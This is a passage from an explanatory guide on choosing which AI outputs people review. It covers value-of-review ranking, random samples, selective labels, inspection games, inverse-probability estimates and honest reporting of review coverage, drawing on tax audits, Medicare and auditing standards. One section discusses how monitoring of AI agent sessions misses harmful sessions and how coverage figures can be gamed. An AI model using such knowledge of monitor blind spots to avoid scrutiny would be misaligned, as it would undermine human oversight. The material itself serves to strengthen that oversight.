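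The studies measured substitutes for losses, such as repairable errors, the accuracy of a total, or agreement with past scores. None had people review AI outputs under competing rules and then measured the resulting losses. Tan and colleagues call for a study with real reviewers before anyone relies on their method for important decisions, and the value-of-review rule needs one too.

A firm could run such a trial by choosing one of two rules at random each morning, without telling the reviewers which. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, value-of-review selection averts €5,000 more in losses a day than expected-loss selection. However, results would vary a lot from day to day, because reviewers correct only about eight errors a day under one rule and five under the other. If the firm compared the rules by the total stakes of the corrected errors, it would need about 17 days with each rule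 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

This measure relies on the firm's own estimates of L. Counting actual losses would avoid that problem, but the firm would then need about 108 days with each rule to detect a difference between them, because most of the day-to-day variation in losses comes from contracts and forecasts, which review hardly affects under either rule.

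The firm could shorten the trial by having reviewers check every output that either rule selects, or 150 outputs a day instead of 100. It could then ignore the 50 summaries that both rules select and compare the other 50 summaries with the 50 forecasts. About eight days would be enough if the firm again used its own estimates of L. Reviewers with 50% more work may tire and miss more errors, so the firm should hire extra reviewers for the trial or spread each day's outputs over more time.

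Even a long trial would reveal little about rare disasters. If one maintenance instruction in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a chemical plant that reviews 100 instructions a day will find one about once every 100 working days. For outputs like these, the plant would have to estimate q from planted errors and rely on its engineers' estimates of p and L.

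## Reserving part of the budget for a random sample

The working formula counts only the loss that a review averts in the output under review. But a review can also change what a firm does with other outputs, so the manager at the building-supplies firm set aside 30 minutes of the clerk's time each day for randomly chosen drafts.

One benefit is better estimates of p and q. Suppose the firm believes that 1% of its product descriptions are wrong. If the clerk checks 37 of them in a week and finds four errors, the firm should raise p, which also raises the value of reviewing every later description. Second reviews of a few approved drafts can correct q in the same way.

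A few reviews can also expose a fault that many outputs share, such as tax missing from every price after a software update. The firm can then correct all the affected outputs.

Random review can also reveal kinds of error that nobody considered when designing the score. If the firm based p on past mistakes in prices and quantities, a description that cites a withdrawn safety standard would get no higher p than any other. The clerk has to read the draft without a checklist to find such errors, and this takes longer. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) similarly checks almost every line in its research audits of randomly selected tax returns, while its ordinary audits focus on specific issues (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

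### Errors recorded only where someone looked

A firm also learns about its outputs from targeted reviews, but mostly about those with high scores. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court that wants to predict who will miss their trial can learn only from defendants who were released, because nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. Medicine has an older version called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, which showed that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors use a definitive test to confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select.

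At the building-supplies firm, a description has stakes of €100 and a correction probability of 0.6. With p estimated at 1%, a three-minute review is worth €0.60, or €0.20 a minute, so the clerk never reaches the descriptions. If p is really 10%, the review is worth €2 a minute, twice the cutoff. But nobody checks the descriptions, so no errors appear in the records and the low score seems correct. Complaints may not reveal the errors either, because customers who gain from a mistake have little reason to report it.

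The opposite mistake, overestimating p, tends to correct itself. If the firm's estimate of p for quotes is too high, the clerk keeps checking quotes, finds few errors, and the estimate falls. The mistakes that remain in a score are therefore mostly underestimates.

Statistical corrections offer limited help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the standard methods for biased samples often fail here, even when the records include everything that influenced the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates when every kind of case has some chance of a recorded outcome and, among cases that look alike in the records, that chance does not depend on the outcome. When these conditions fail, the data may support only a range of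 possible values.

Differences between reviewers can make up for some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that cases often reach decision makers more or less by chance, so a case with no recorded outcome might have had one under a different decision maker. The method doesn't help with product descriptions if every clerk skips them.

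A firm can have a clerk check any description, whereas a court can't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Random review meets both conditions for exact estimates because every output has a chance of selection and that chance doesn't depend on whether the output is wrong.

### A fault shared by 5,000 outputs

Suppose a firm's AI system has produced 5,000 outputs since a software update, and the firm will release them tonight. There is a 10% chance that the update raised the error rate from 1% to 20%. Each error costs €50. The firm can roll back the update and produce the outputs again for €8,000, which would return the error rate to 1%.

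A faulty update would cause 950 extra errors and a loss of €47,500. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the expected loss is €4,750, which is less than the €8,000 cost of rolling back. Without more information, the firm should release the outputs. It should roll back only if the chance of a fault is above about 17% (€8,000 ÷ €47,500).

Now suppose that perfect reviewers check 20 outputs picked by chance, and the firm rolls back if they find two or more errors. This happens 93.1% of the time if the update is faulty and 1.7% of the time if it isn't. Rolling back a faulty update saves €39,500 after the €8,000 cost, so the expected gain is

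10% × 93.1% × €39,500 − 90% × 1.7% × €8,000 = about €3,555.

That is about €178 per review. Under the working formula, each review is worth only €1.45, because a randomly chosen output has a 2.9% chance of being wrong and an error costs €50. Nearly all the value comes from the decision about the outputs nobody reviewed.

Two errors are the right trigger because a single error raises no alarm. After one error in 20 reviews, the chance of a fault is about 4%, and after two it is about 49%. The best trigger depends on the sample size:

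| Random reviews | Roll back after | Expected gain | Gain per additional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 error | €2,303 | €461 |
| 10 | 1 error | €2,837 | €107 |
| 20 | 2 errors | €3,555 | €72 |
| 40 | 3 errors | €3,865 | €15 |

A random sample can be worth at most €3,950, the value of knowing for certain whether the update was faulty. The value of each additional review falls quickly, but even the last 20 of the 40 reviews are worth about ten times the value given by the working formula.

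The result holds with imperfect reviewers and a lower chance of a fault. If reviewers notice only 60% of errors, 20 reviews still gain about €2,830, and the firm should then roll back after a single error. If the chance of a fault is 1% instead of 10%, the firm should wait for three errors before rolling back, and the 20 reviews gain about €306, or €15 each.

It matters that the reviewers pick the outputs at random. If they checked the 20 highest-scoring outputs, finding two errors might be normal, and they could miss a fault that affects only low-scoring outputs.

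A random sample of twenty reviews would hardly distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1%, but the firm wouldn't roll back for that increase anyway, because it would cost only €2,500. Errors that are rare but very harmful are a greater danger. A random sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss the chemical plant's one dangerous instruction in 10,000, for example.

### Tax audits by score and by chance

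The IRS audits some returns to collect unpaid tax, and a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one selection rule could do both. They simulated different rules on returns for 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random, so they already knew what an audit of each return had found. Each year a rule picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and the results became available a year later. Every rule began with two years of random selection.

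In the table, bias is how far the estimate of average underpayment was from the truth across 20 runs, and spread is how much it varied between runs (one standard deviation).

| Selection | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
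| Random, weighted towards high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Reserving 10% of the budget for a random sample reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error, and cut the bias by more than half. The weighted rule gave every return a known chance of selection, which removed nearly all the bias but made individual estimates much less reliable. This tradeoff matters more for reporting total error than for choosing which outputs to review.

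The random share did not improve selection in this test, since the rule without one found the most unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that imperfect predictions and yearly changes in the mix of returns made this rule explore by accident. They warn that such accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population and budget. The rule also started with a sound set of examples from two years of random selection, which a firm that has always chosen outputs for review by score doesn't have.

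The IRS used to select about 15,000 returns a year for its random sample, but has since made the sample much smaller. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a new design that uses AI models. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns from groups designed to reveal new kinds of non-compliance, and every return had some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because an audit was likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. Some classes of return are affected more than others. For example, the sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low earners, and now includes fewer than 500 a year.

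Targeted audits can't simply replace random ones. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, recommends using audit results to improve the agency's selection models, which were trained on tax returns but not on audit results. Results from targeted audits alone would mainly correct the models' predictions for returns they already rate as risky. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models did better than its earlier methods. A random sample would provide a baseline for that comparison.

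### Learning which tasks need more checks

A firm that uses AI for many tasks may not know in advance how reliable it is at each one. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human checks between such tasks. Their goal was to estimate averages, such as the mean answer to a survey question, by using human answers to correct AI predictions. The best number of checks for a task is proportional to

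√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per check),

where difficulty is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions. A task that is four times as difficult should therefore get twice as many checks.

Each task's difficulty is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it from the checks. It also adds a bonus for tasks with few checks so far, so that a few lucky early results don't end the checks on a task. In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 checks, the expected error was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% when every task got the same number of checks.

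The advantage was much smaller on real data. For 68 survey questions with predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, the method matched the accuracy of equal division with at most 4.5% fewer checks. Below about 1,650 checks, or 24 per question, equal division did better. If the first people to answer a yes/no question mostly agreed, the method lowered its estimate of the question's difficulty and gave it few further checks, even though the estimated average answer was still wrong.

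Ye and colleagues also tested a rule that usually followed the current estimates but sometimes picked a question at random, less often over time. On the survey questions, its expected error levelled off after 2,000 checks at about 3.5% above the best possible, because it rarely returned to questions whose early difficulty estimates were too low. A firm that reduces its random share too quickly could likewise neglect a class of outputs whose first few reviews were clean.

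### How large the share should be

No single percentage suits every firm. Besides the 10% in the tax study, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) used an even mix of random and targeted selection for the comparison methods in one experiment. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), selection by uncertainty worked best with a median of 75% weight on random sampling, because selecting by uncertainty alone left parts of the population almost unsampled. The paper's own selection method generally didn't need extra random sampling. These studies aimed for accurate estimates, so their random shares are probably too high for a firm that mainly wants to prevent losses.

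The share of the budget reserved for random sampling can also depend on how good the scores are. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate how large a model's errors are for different cases, then calculate which mix of random and uncertainty-based selection gives the most precise result. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they choose the mix that performs best in the worst case, assuming the estimates are off by no more than a set margin. In one test, they deliberately trained a model on too little data and used it to help estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. Selecting people by the model's uncertainty gave less accurate results than selecting them at random, and the mix did better than either.

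For detecting a fault, the number of random reviews matters more than the percentage. Twenty reviews estimate the error rate in 50,000 outputs almost as precisely as in 5,000, so a firm with more outputs can review a smaller share of them at random. Showing that p is below 1% takes about 300 random reviews that find no errors, or 27 working days for the clerk, who has time for about eleven a day. The manager should therefore raise the share after a model update or when the firm starts using AI for a new kind of work, and can lower it after a long stable period.

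### Dividing the sample between classes

A simple random draw gives the most reviews to the most common outputs. Each day the clerk leaves 100 small invoices and 200 product descriptions unreviewed. Over a five-day week, the 150 minutes reserved for the random sample would cover about 19 invoices and 37 descriptions.

*Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into classes and draws separately from each. If the firm wants to estimate the total expected loss in the unreviewed outputs, the square-root rule makes the number of reviews in a class proportional to

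total stakes × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(minutes per review).

Suppose a small invoice has stakes of €200 and a 2% chance of error. The two classes then have total stakes of €20,000 a day each. Invoices are quicker to check and more often wrong, so they should get more of the reviews, about 40 a week compared with 23 for descriptions.

This calculation uses the same estimates of p that the sample is supposed to correct. If the firm thinks descriptions are almost never wrong, the rule gives them almost no reviews, and the selective-labels problem returns. A minimum number of reviews for each class, such as ten a week, prevents this.

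A firm can also stratify its random sample by how it treats the outputs. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) sorted AI-assigned labels into tiers, one of which the system accepted automatically. Three trained researchers, who didn't know which model had produced each label, checked a random 20% of every tier (1,242 items). The error rate they found in the automatic tier gave an estimate of the error rate among the labels nobody had checked.

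### Making the selection unpredictable

The ranking so far has kept p fixed, but p can rise if the people who produce outputs know which ones won't be reviewed. Suppose the firm pays contractors to write product descriptions with AI and to check each draft themselves. Each check takes €3 worth of a contractor's time. A reviewer recognises 60% of the unchecked drafts they review, and the firm deducts €100 from the contractor's pay for each one recognised.

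If the firm reviews a random share *a* of the drafts, skipping a check saves the contractor €3 and costs an average of *a* × 60% × €100 in deductions. The two are equal when *a* is 5%. At 6%, contractors who know the odds do better by checking every draft, including the 94% that nobody at the firm will read. If the firm instead reviews only descriptions of products that cost more than €1,000, contractors can safely skip checking all the others. A larger deduction wouldn't change this, because it would never apply to those drafts.

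Game theorists call this an *inspection game* and have used such games since the 1960s to study arms-control inspections. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If contractors always check their drafts, the firm's reviews find nothing and the firm has reason to stop, but once it stops, contractors can skip their checks. In the stable outcome, the firm reviews 5% of drafts, just enough that contractors gain nothing by skipping, and contractors skip just often enough to make a review worth its cost. If a review costs €1.50 and an unchecked draft costs the firm €25 unless a reviewer catches it, contractors skip 10% of their checks. The firm then loses about €2.50 per draft.

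The firm does better if it can commit to reviewing 6% of drafts whatever the reviews find. The contractors then have no reason to skip their checks, and the policy costs about €0.09 per draft. The reviews keep the error rate low, and it would rise if they stopped. But because the reviews will find almost no unchecked drafts, a manager who puts the new, low p into the working formula will wrongly conclude that the reviews are a waste of time.

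This argument assumes that contractors know the odds and care only about money, so the true deterrent effect could be larger or smaller. Tax authorities still take deterrence seriously. According to TIGTA, the IRS selects returns mainly to encourage voluntary compliance, and that objective includes selecting enough returns from every class. Henderson and colleagues did not study how audits affect tax evasion, so their revenue figures may understate the value of random audits.

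An AI system's outputs can come to fit the score used to select them for review, even if nobody intends it. If reviewers see only high-scoring outputs, and developers adjust the system until reviewers flag fewer of them, the adjustments may do little to improve the lower-scoring outputs.

The firm should have software draw the sample after contractors submit their drafts, to keep the selection unpredictable. A clerk who picks "a few at random" may have habits that contractors can learn. Keeping the score secret also helps, and the published version of TIGTA's report omits part of its description of one selection model. The firm can still publish its cutoff value, as long as outputs below the cutoff remain in the random draw.

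### What the random share costs

Critics argue that random review uses scarce time on outputs that are probably fine. At the building-supplies firm, the clerk could instead spend the 30 minutes on 15 more small invoices and avert €30 of expected loss. Random reviews of invoices and descriptions that would otherwise go unreviewed avert about €12, so the random share costs the firm about €18 a day.

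One discovery can repay the cost of random review many times over. If random reviews show that 10% of descriptions are wrong instead of 1%, checking all 200 would prevent €1,200 in losses a day and take ten more hours of a clerk's time, which would cost €300. The net gain from a single day, €900, would pay for 50 days of random review.

The objection is stronger when a review burdens someone other than the reviewer. Henderson and colleagues note that critics fault random tax audits for burdening honest taxpayers and ignoring areas where non-compliance is already known. In their data, more than half of the random audits changed almost nothing, compared with 37% of the audits chosen by score. Checking a product description burdens nobody else unless it delays the release.

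Some of the same knowledge can be gained with less effort. Planted errors measure q without a random sample. The IRS recently identified a new compliance risk, involving a deduction for business income, from the early reviews staff use to decide which returns to audit.

The critics are right when the firm will never repeat the batch, can't roll it back, and nobody who produced it will change their behavior based on the chance of review. What the clerk learns from a random draft then can't affect what happens to the others, so the clerk should spend all of the available time on the outputs with the highest value per minute of review.

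## Reporting review coverage

A firm may have to tell clients, managers or regulators how much of its AI system's work people review. The usual figure is *count coverage*, the share of outputs that someone reviewed. An alternative is *stakes-weighted coverage*, the reviewed outputs' share of the total stakes. Both are easy to calculate, but a firm can raise either one without preventing any more loss.

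### Equal coverage, unequal results

In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, reviewers had time for 100, so count coverage is 10% under every selection rule. The batch's total stakes are €865,000, and its expected loss is €86,200.

| Selection | Count coverage | Stakes-weighted coverage | Share of expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes-only | 10% | 75.1% | 6.4% |
| Uncertainty-only | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
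| Expected-loss | 10% | 28.9% | 12.8% |
| Value-of-review | 10% | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Random (average) | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |

Stakes-only selection has the highest stakes-weighted coverage because the 50 contracts and 50 forecasts it selects have €650,000 at stake. But nearly all the contracts are right and reviewers can rarely correct the forecasts, so it prevents only about a third as much loss as value-of-review selection. A client who hears that people check 75% of the AI system's work by value would probably expect much better protection.

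Coverage weighted by expected loss instead of stakes still overstates how much loss review averts. The outputs picked by expected-loss selection account for 81% of the batch's expected loss, but reviewing them averts only 13%.

Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would avert only €22,580, or 26% of the expected loss, because reviewers would leave most of the wrong forecasts uncorrected. Selecting outputs by value of review averts 71% as much loss with a tenth of the reviews.

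The share of expected loss averted is the most informative of these figures, but nobody can observe it directly. The firm calculates it from its own estimates of p, q and L, so readers also need evidence that those estimates are sound.

### What targeted review reveals about the error rate

On average, 115.5 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, an error rate of 11.55%. None of the targeted rules would show this.

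| Selection | Reviewed outputs that are wrong | Reviewed outputs that reviewers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes-only | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Uncertainty-only | 50% | 45% |
| Expected-loss | 25% | 5% |
| Value-of-review | 10% | 8% |
| Random | 11.55% | about 8.6% |

The middle column differs from the true rate because each rule picks outputs unlike the rest. The last column is lower than the middle one because reviewers don't correct every error. A firm that published its correction rate as its error rate could therefore report anything from 1.25% to 45% for the same batch, depending on how it chose what to review.

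The 10% error rate under value-of-review selection is close to the true rate only by coincidence, because all 100 reviewed outputs are financial summaries. If the error rate of routine replies doubled from 5% to 10%, the batch's true rate would rise to about 15%, but the rate among reviewed outputs would stay at 10%.

Random selection removes the distortion in the middle column but not the one in the last column. To estimate the error rate, the firm should either check the random outputs more thoroughly than usual, for example with a second reviewer, or correct for missed errors. If reviewers notice 60% of planted errors and find real errors in 6% of the random outputs, the true rate is probably about 10%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and false alarms are rare.

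### Weighting each error by its chance of selection

A firm can estimate its error rate even if some outputs are more likely to be reviewed than others, but it must know each output's chance of review, and that chance must be above zero.

Suppose software gives each of 100 high-scoring outputs a 50% chance of review and each of 900 low-scoring outputs a 5% chance. Reviewers find 10 errors in the 50 high-scoring outputs they check and two in the 45 low-scoring ones. Errors make up 12.6% of the reviewed outputs (12 of 95), which overestimates the error rate across all 1,000 outputs because high-scoring outputs are over-represented among those reviewed.

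The *inverse-probability estimator* corrects this by counting each error as 1 divided by the output's chance of selection:

estimated number of errors = sum over the errors found of (1 ÷ probability of selection).

Each error in a high-scoring output counts as 2 and each error in a low-scoring output as 20. The estimate is 10 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 60 errors, or 6% of the 1,000 outputs. The estimate is right on average because an output with a 5% chance of review is reviewed in about one sample in twenty but counts twenty times when it is. Statisticians also call the method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

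The firm can estimate losses the same way, by multiplying each error's weight by its cost. If the high-scoring errors would have cost €500 each and the low-scoring ones €50 each, the estimated loss without review is €12,000 (10 × 2 × €500 + 2 × 20 × €50).

Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more error found among the low-scoring outputs would raise it from 60 to 80. Two errors in 45 reviews are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%, so the firm should publish an interval with the estimate.

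The estimator counts zero errors among outputs that have no chance of selection, because those outputs never appear in the records. Under value-of-review selection, the batch's 100 summaries are certain to be reviewed and the other 900 outputs have no chance. Even with perfect reviewers, the estimator would give 10 errors in 1,000, or 1%, and miss the 105.5 errors expected among the other 900. Adding a small random draw from those 900 would fix this. The software has to record each output's chance of selection at the time of the draw, because nobody can later work out the odds that a clerk would have hand-picked a particular draft.

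### Whether the budget is large enough

The cutoff value is more useful than coverage because a firm can compare it directly with the cost of another review. Coverage doesn't show how much review the firm should pay for. Reviewing ten per cent of outputs may be too much if errors would do little harm, or far too little if the outputs are maintenance instructions at a chemical plant.

Suppose each review in the batch costs €20:

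| Reviews | Cost | Loss averted | Share of expected loss | Cutoff value per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €2,000 | €16,000 | 18.6% | €60 |
| 150 | €3,000 | €19,000 | 22.0% | €50 |
| 200 | €4,000 | €21,500 | 24.9% | €4.50 |
| 1,000 | €20,000 | €22,580 | 26.2% | – |

After 100 reviews, the best output left to review is a forecast. Reviewing it would cost €20 and avert €60 in losses, so the budget is too small. The firm should review 200 outputs, which would cover all the summaries, forecasts and contracts. The second hundred reviews cost €2,000 and avert €5,500. After that, the best output left is an ambiguous tag, and reviewing it would avert only €4.50, so the firm should stop. Reviewing the other 800 outputs would cost €16,000 and avert €1,080.

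The average return on review doesn't show whether adding more review is worthwhile. The first 100 reviews avert €8 in losses for every euro spent, and 200 reviews still avert more than €5 per euro, but the 201st would lose money. A firm that keeps adding reviewers as long as the average return looks good will hire too many.

A high cutoff can also be a sign of poor selection. Under stakes-only selection, reviewers check contracts, where a review is worth €50, and leave summaries, where a review is worth €160. Publishing the lowest value among the targeted reviews next to the cutoff would reveal this. If the cutoff is higher than that value, the firm could avert more loss without paying for more reviews.

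Park and colleagues suggest reporting the errors left at several review budgets instead of one. In their test with 720 answers, using their full score, the share of errors left after repair fell from 90.3% with a 5% budget to 71.6% with 20% and 55.6% with 40%. The share could not fall below 55.6% because their rules counted the remaining errors as beyond repair. Unlike a single coverage figure, results at several budgets show a manager where extra review stops helping.

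### How auditors separate selection from sampling

Financial auditors face a similar problem because they rarely have time to check every transaction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors can test all the items in an account, select specific items or draw a sample.

Auditors may select specific items because they look suspicious, have a history of error, or exceed a certain amount. Under the standard, the aim of testing by amount is to verify a large proportion of an account's total value, which is the same as stakes-weighted coverage. But auditors cannot project what they find in items selected in any of these ways to the whole account.

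AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, requires auditors who test a sample of individual transactions to project the misstatements they find to the population from which they drew the sample.

For example, suppose an auditor checks every invoice above €10,000 and finds €4,000 of errors. The smaller invoices add up to €1 million. The auditor draws a random sample of them worth €50,000 and finds €500 of errors, or 1%. Applying that rate to all the smaller invoices gives €10,000 of errors, so the estimate for the whole account is €14,000. The €4,000 needs no projection because the auditor checked every large invoice. Projecting it to the smaller invoices would be a mistake, since errors in large invoices may have different causes.

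Auditors also distinguish two reasons why a test can miss errors. Sampling risk comes from checking only some items, and it falls as the sample grows. PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor checks everything, because the auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement or use a procedure that can't reveal it. For instance, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books won't uncover debts that the company never recorded.

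If an AI agent's actions don't all reach the log, people can review every logged action and still miss important ones. When a firm reports count coverage, it should therefore explain how it knows its list of outputs is complete.

### Medicare's random sample and its targeted reviews

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, reports random and targeted checks separately. In its fee-for-service branch, doctors, hospitals and suppliers send a claim for each service, and contractors pay it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has measured the rate of improper payments with a random sample since 2003. Government inspectors had measured it since 1996 with samples of about 6,000 claims a year, too few to give separate rates for types of service or provider.

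The sample now contains about 37,500 claims a year, and CMS stratifies it so that it can also calculate rates for particular services and contractors. Independent medical reviewers check each claim against the provider's records. CMS processes over one billion fee-for-service claims a year, so the sample covers fewer than one in 25,000. It supports a national estimate even though it leaves almost all individual claims unchecked.

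For fiscal year 2025, CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* gives these results:

| Type of claim | Improper payment rate | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 24.12% | $2.27 billion |
| Part B providers, such as doctors | 8.44% | $9.62 billion |
| Part A providers, excluding most hospital inpatient care | 6.67% | $13.20 billion |
| Hospital inpatient care at preset rates | 3.15% | $4.61 billion |
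| All | 6.55% | $28.83 billion |

Medical equipment has the highest rate but the smallest total. An official who saw only the rates might send most reviewers there, while one who saw only the totals might send them to Part A. Neither column shows how much of the money a review would save, so an official would still need to estimate q.

The overall rate for fiscal year 2026 was 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The article says that the amount rose by 0.77%, but the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points and the amount by about 18%. The new rate is based on claims from July 2024 to June 2025, so some of them were well over a year old when it was published. A similar delay would be worse for an AI system, since the firm might have replaced the model by then. A coverage report should give the dates and model versions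 that its sample covers.

An improper payment isn't necessarily a loss. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, notes that the term includes payments that reviewers had too little information to judge. These made up most improper payments across CMS's programmes in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026). A firm's random sample will also contain outputs that reviewers can't judge, and the firm should count these separately. Treating them as correct would make the AI system look better than the evidence supports, and treating them all as wrong would overstate the loss.

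CMS's *Targeted Probe and Educate* explains that Medicare contractors use data analysis to find providers with high error rates or unusual billing, and services that have high national error rates and are a financial risk. They review 20 to 40 of a provider's claims, explain any errors and allow at least 45 days for improvement before they check again. A provider can go through up to three rounds, and one that still fails may have every claim reviewed before payment.

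Medicare contractors are not supposed to choose compliant providers for review, so the results can't show how common errors are among providers in general. CMS has added a programme for providers who bill too little to attract the usual reviews, but contractors still pick the riskiest of them, so the providers reviewed are not a random sample either.

After each round, the provider gets two rates. *Top Provider Questions*, from the contractor CGS, defines the claim error rate as the share of reviewed claims with an error and the payment error rate as the share of dollars in error. The two rates can differ widely. If 10 of 20 claims have errors but only $1,000 of $20,000 is in error, the claim error rate is 50% and the payment error rate is 5%.

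People closely examine few Medicare claims. GAO found that four types of contractor together reviewed about 1.4 million of more than a billion claims in 2012, according to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders. That is less than 1%, including the random sample.

CMS also reports that its efforts to prevent and recover improper payments saved Medicare an estimated $26.3 billion in fiscal year 2024, or $14.60 for every dollar spent. This is an average return, so it doesn't show what the next dollar would save. Readers also can't calculate the error rate from it, because larger savings might come from more errors or from better reviewers.

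### Human review in AI rules and statements

Few of these distinctions appear in rules about AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. The article sets no minimum share of outputs that people must review and no minimum correction rate.

The Act comes close to requiring full count coverage for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Organisations may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If each person would reject 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 16% of false matches would get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake,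 and the rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

California bars health insurers from letting software deny care, but the ban leaves a similar gap. An insurer could truthfully report that humans reviewed 100% of denials even if its doctors approved nearly all of the software's recommendations in seconds.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on error rates. Article 15 requires online services, apart from most small firms, to report at least once a year on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The article itself doesn't specify how to choose the decisions used to calculate those figures. The share of appeals that succeed would have the same flaw as an error rate from targeted review, because users decide which removals to appeal, and nobody appeals against a harmful post that the software wrongly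 left online.

Company figures can be incomplete too. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, so people probably reviewed about twice as many as before. If the company also counted automated reviews, it could report coverage of at least 84%, the share of pull requests with an AI review.

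Reports on monitoring AI agents need the same care. Suppose a developer's software scans all 100,000 of its agents' sessions in a week and flags 200, and people read every flagged session. The developer could claim that it monitors 100% of sessions and that people review 100% of flagged sessions, but people have read only 0.2% of all sessions. If the software flags half of the harmful sessions and people prevent the harm in 40% of those, the whole process prevents harm in 20% of harmful sessions. The developer can't estimate how many harmful sessions the software missed unless people also read a random sample of the other 99,800.

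### A specimen report

The table shows what a monthly report might contain for a firm that produces the batch of 1,000 outputs on each of 20 working days. Each day, reviewers check the 100 summaries and 10 outputs that software picks at random from the other 900.

| Item | Entry for the month | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and reviews | 20,000 outputs, 2,000 targeted reviews (10%) and 200 random reviews (1%) | Pick the quickest outputs, or glance at each one |
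| Stakes reviewed | €4.0 million of €17.3 million by targeted review (23%), about €0.15 million by random review (1%) | Review large outputs that are almost certainly right, or overstate the stakes of those already selected |
| Selection rule | Highest p × q × L, with a random draw from the rest | Publish the rule but make unrecorded exceptions |
| Random-sample error rate | 23 of 200 wrong (11.5%, 95% interval about 7% to 17%) | Check carelessly, ignore minor errors or redraw an unwelcome sample |
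| Measured q | Summaries 0.80 (48 of 60 planted errors), contracts 0.50 (10 of 20), forecasts 0.05 (2 of 40) | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers |
| Residual expected loss | €1.40 million of €1.72 million, including €1.2 million from forecasts | Lower the estimates of p and L, or raise q |
| Cutoff value | €60 a review, compared with a cost of €20 | Understate the value of reviewing what is left |
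| Classes never reviewed | 1,200 replies sent at night, outside all the figures above | Merge them with a class that gets some reviews |

The 11.5% applies only to the 18,000 outputs in the random draw. Each error in the sample stands for 90, which gives an estimated 2,070 errors among those outputs. Reviewers also corrected 160 errors in the summaries, which suggests about 200 in total at a q of 0.80. The firm's overall error rate is then about 11.4%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 16%. The firm can't confirm this figure until the sales results show which of the sampled forecasts were wrong.

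Suppose the 23 errors were in 11 tags, eight replies and four forecasts. Weighted by stakes, they represent about €1.1 million of losses without review, compared with the €1.32 million that the firm's estimates predict for the same outputs. The two figures agree reasonably well, but the agreement depends almost entirely on the four forecasts. The sample would also contain only about 11 contracts, too few to check whether 1% of contracts are wrong.

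The residual expected loss also needs a range. It would be €1.1 million if forecasts were wrong 30% of the time instead of 40%, and €1.7 million if they were wrong 50% of the time.

Count coverage is probably the easiest figure to game. The clerk at the building-supplies firm spent 270 minutes reviewing 41 contracts, large invoices and quotes, which were 12% of the outputs left for targeted review. In the same time, the clerk could have checked 100 small invoices and 23 product descriptions. Coverage would have tripled to 36%, which a manager with a coverage target might well call an improvement, but the loss averted would have fallen from €2,370 to about €214.

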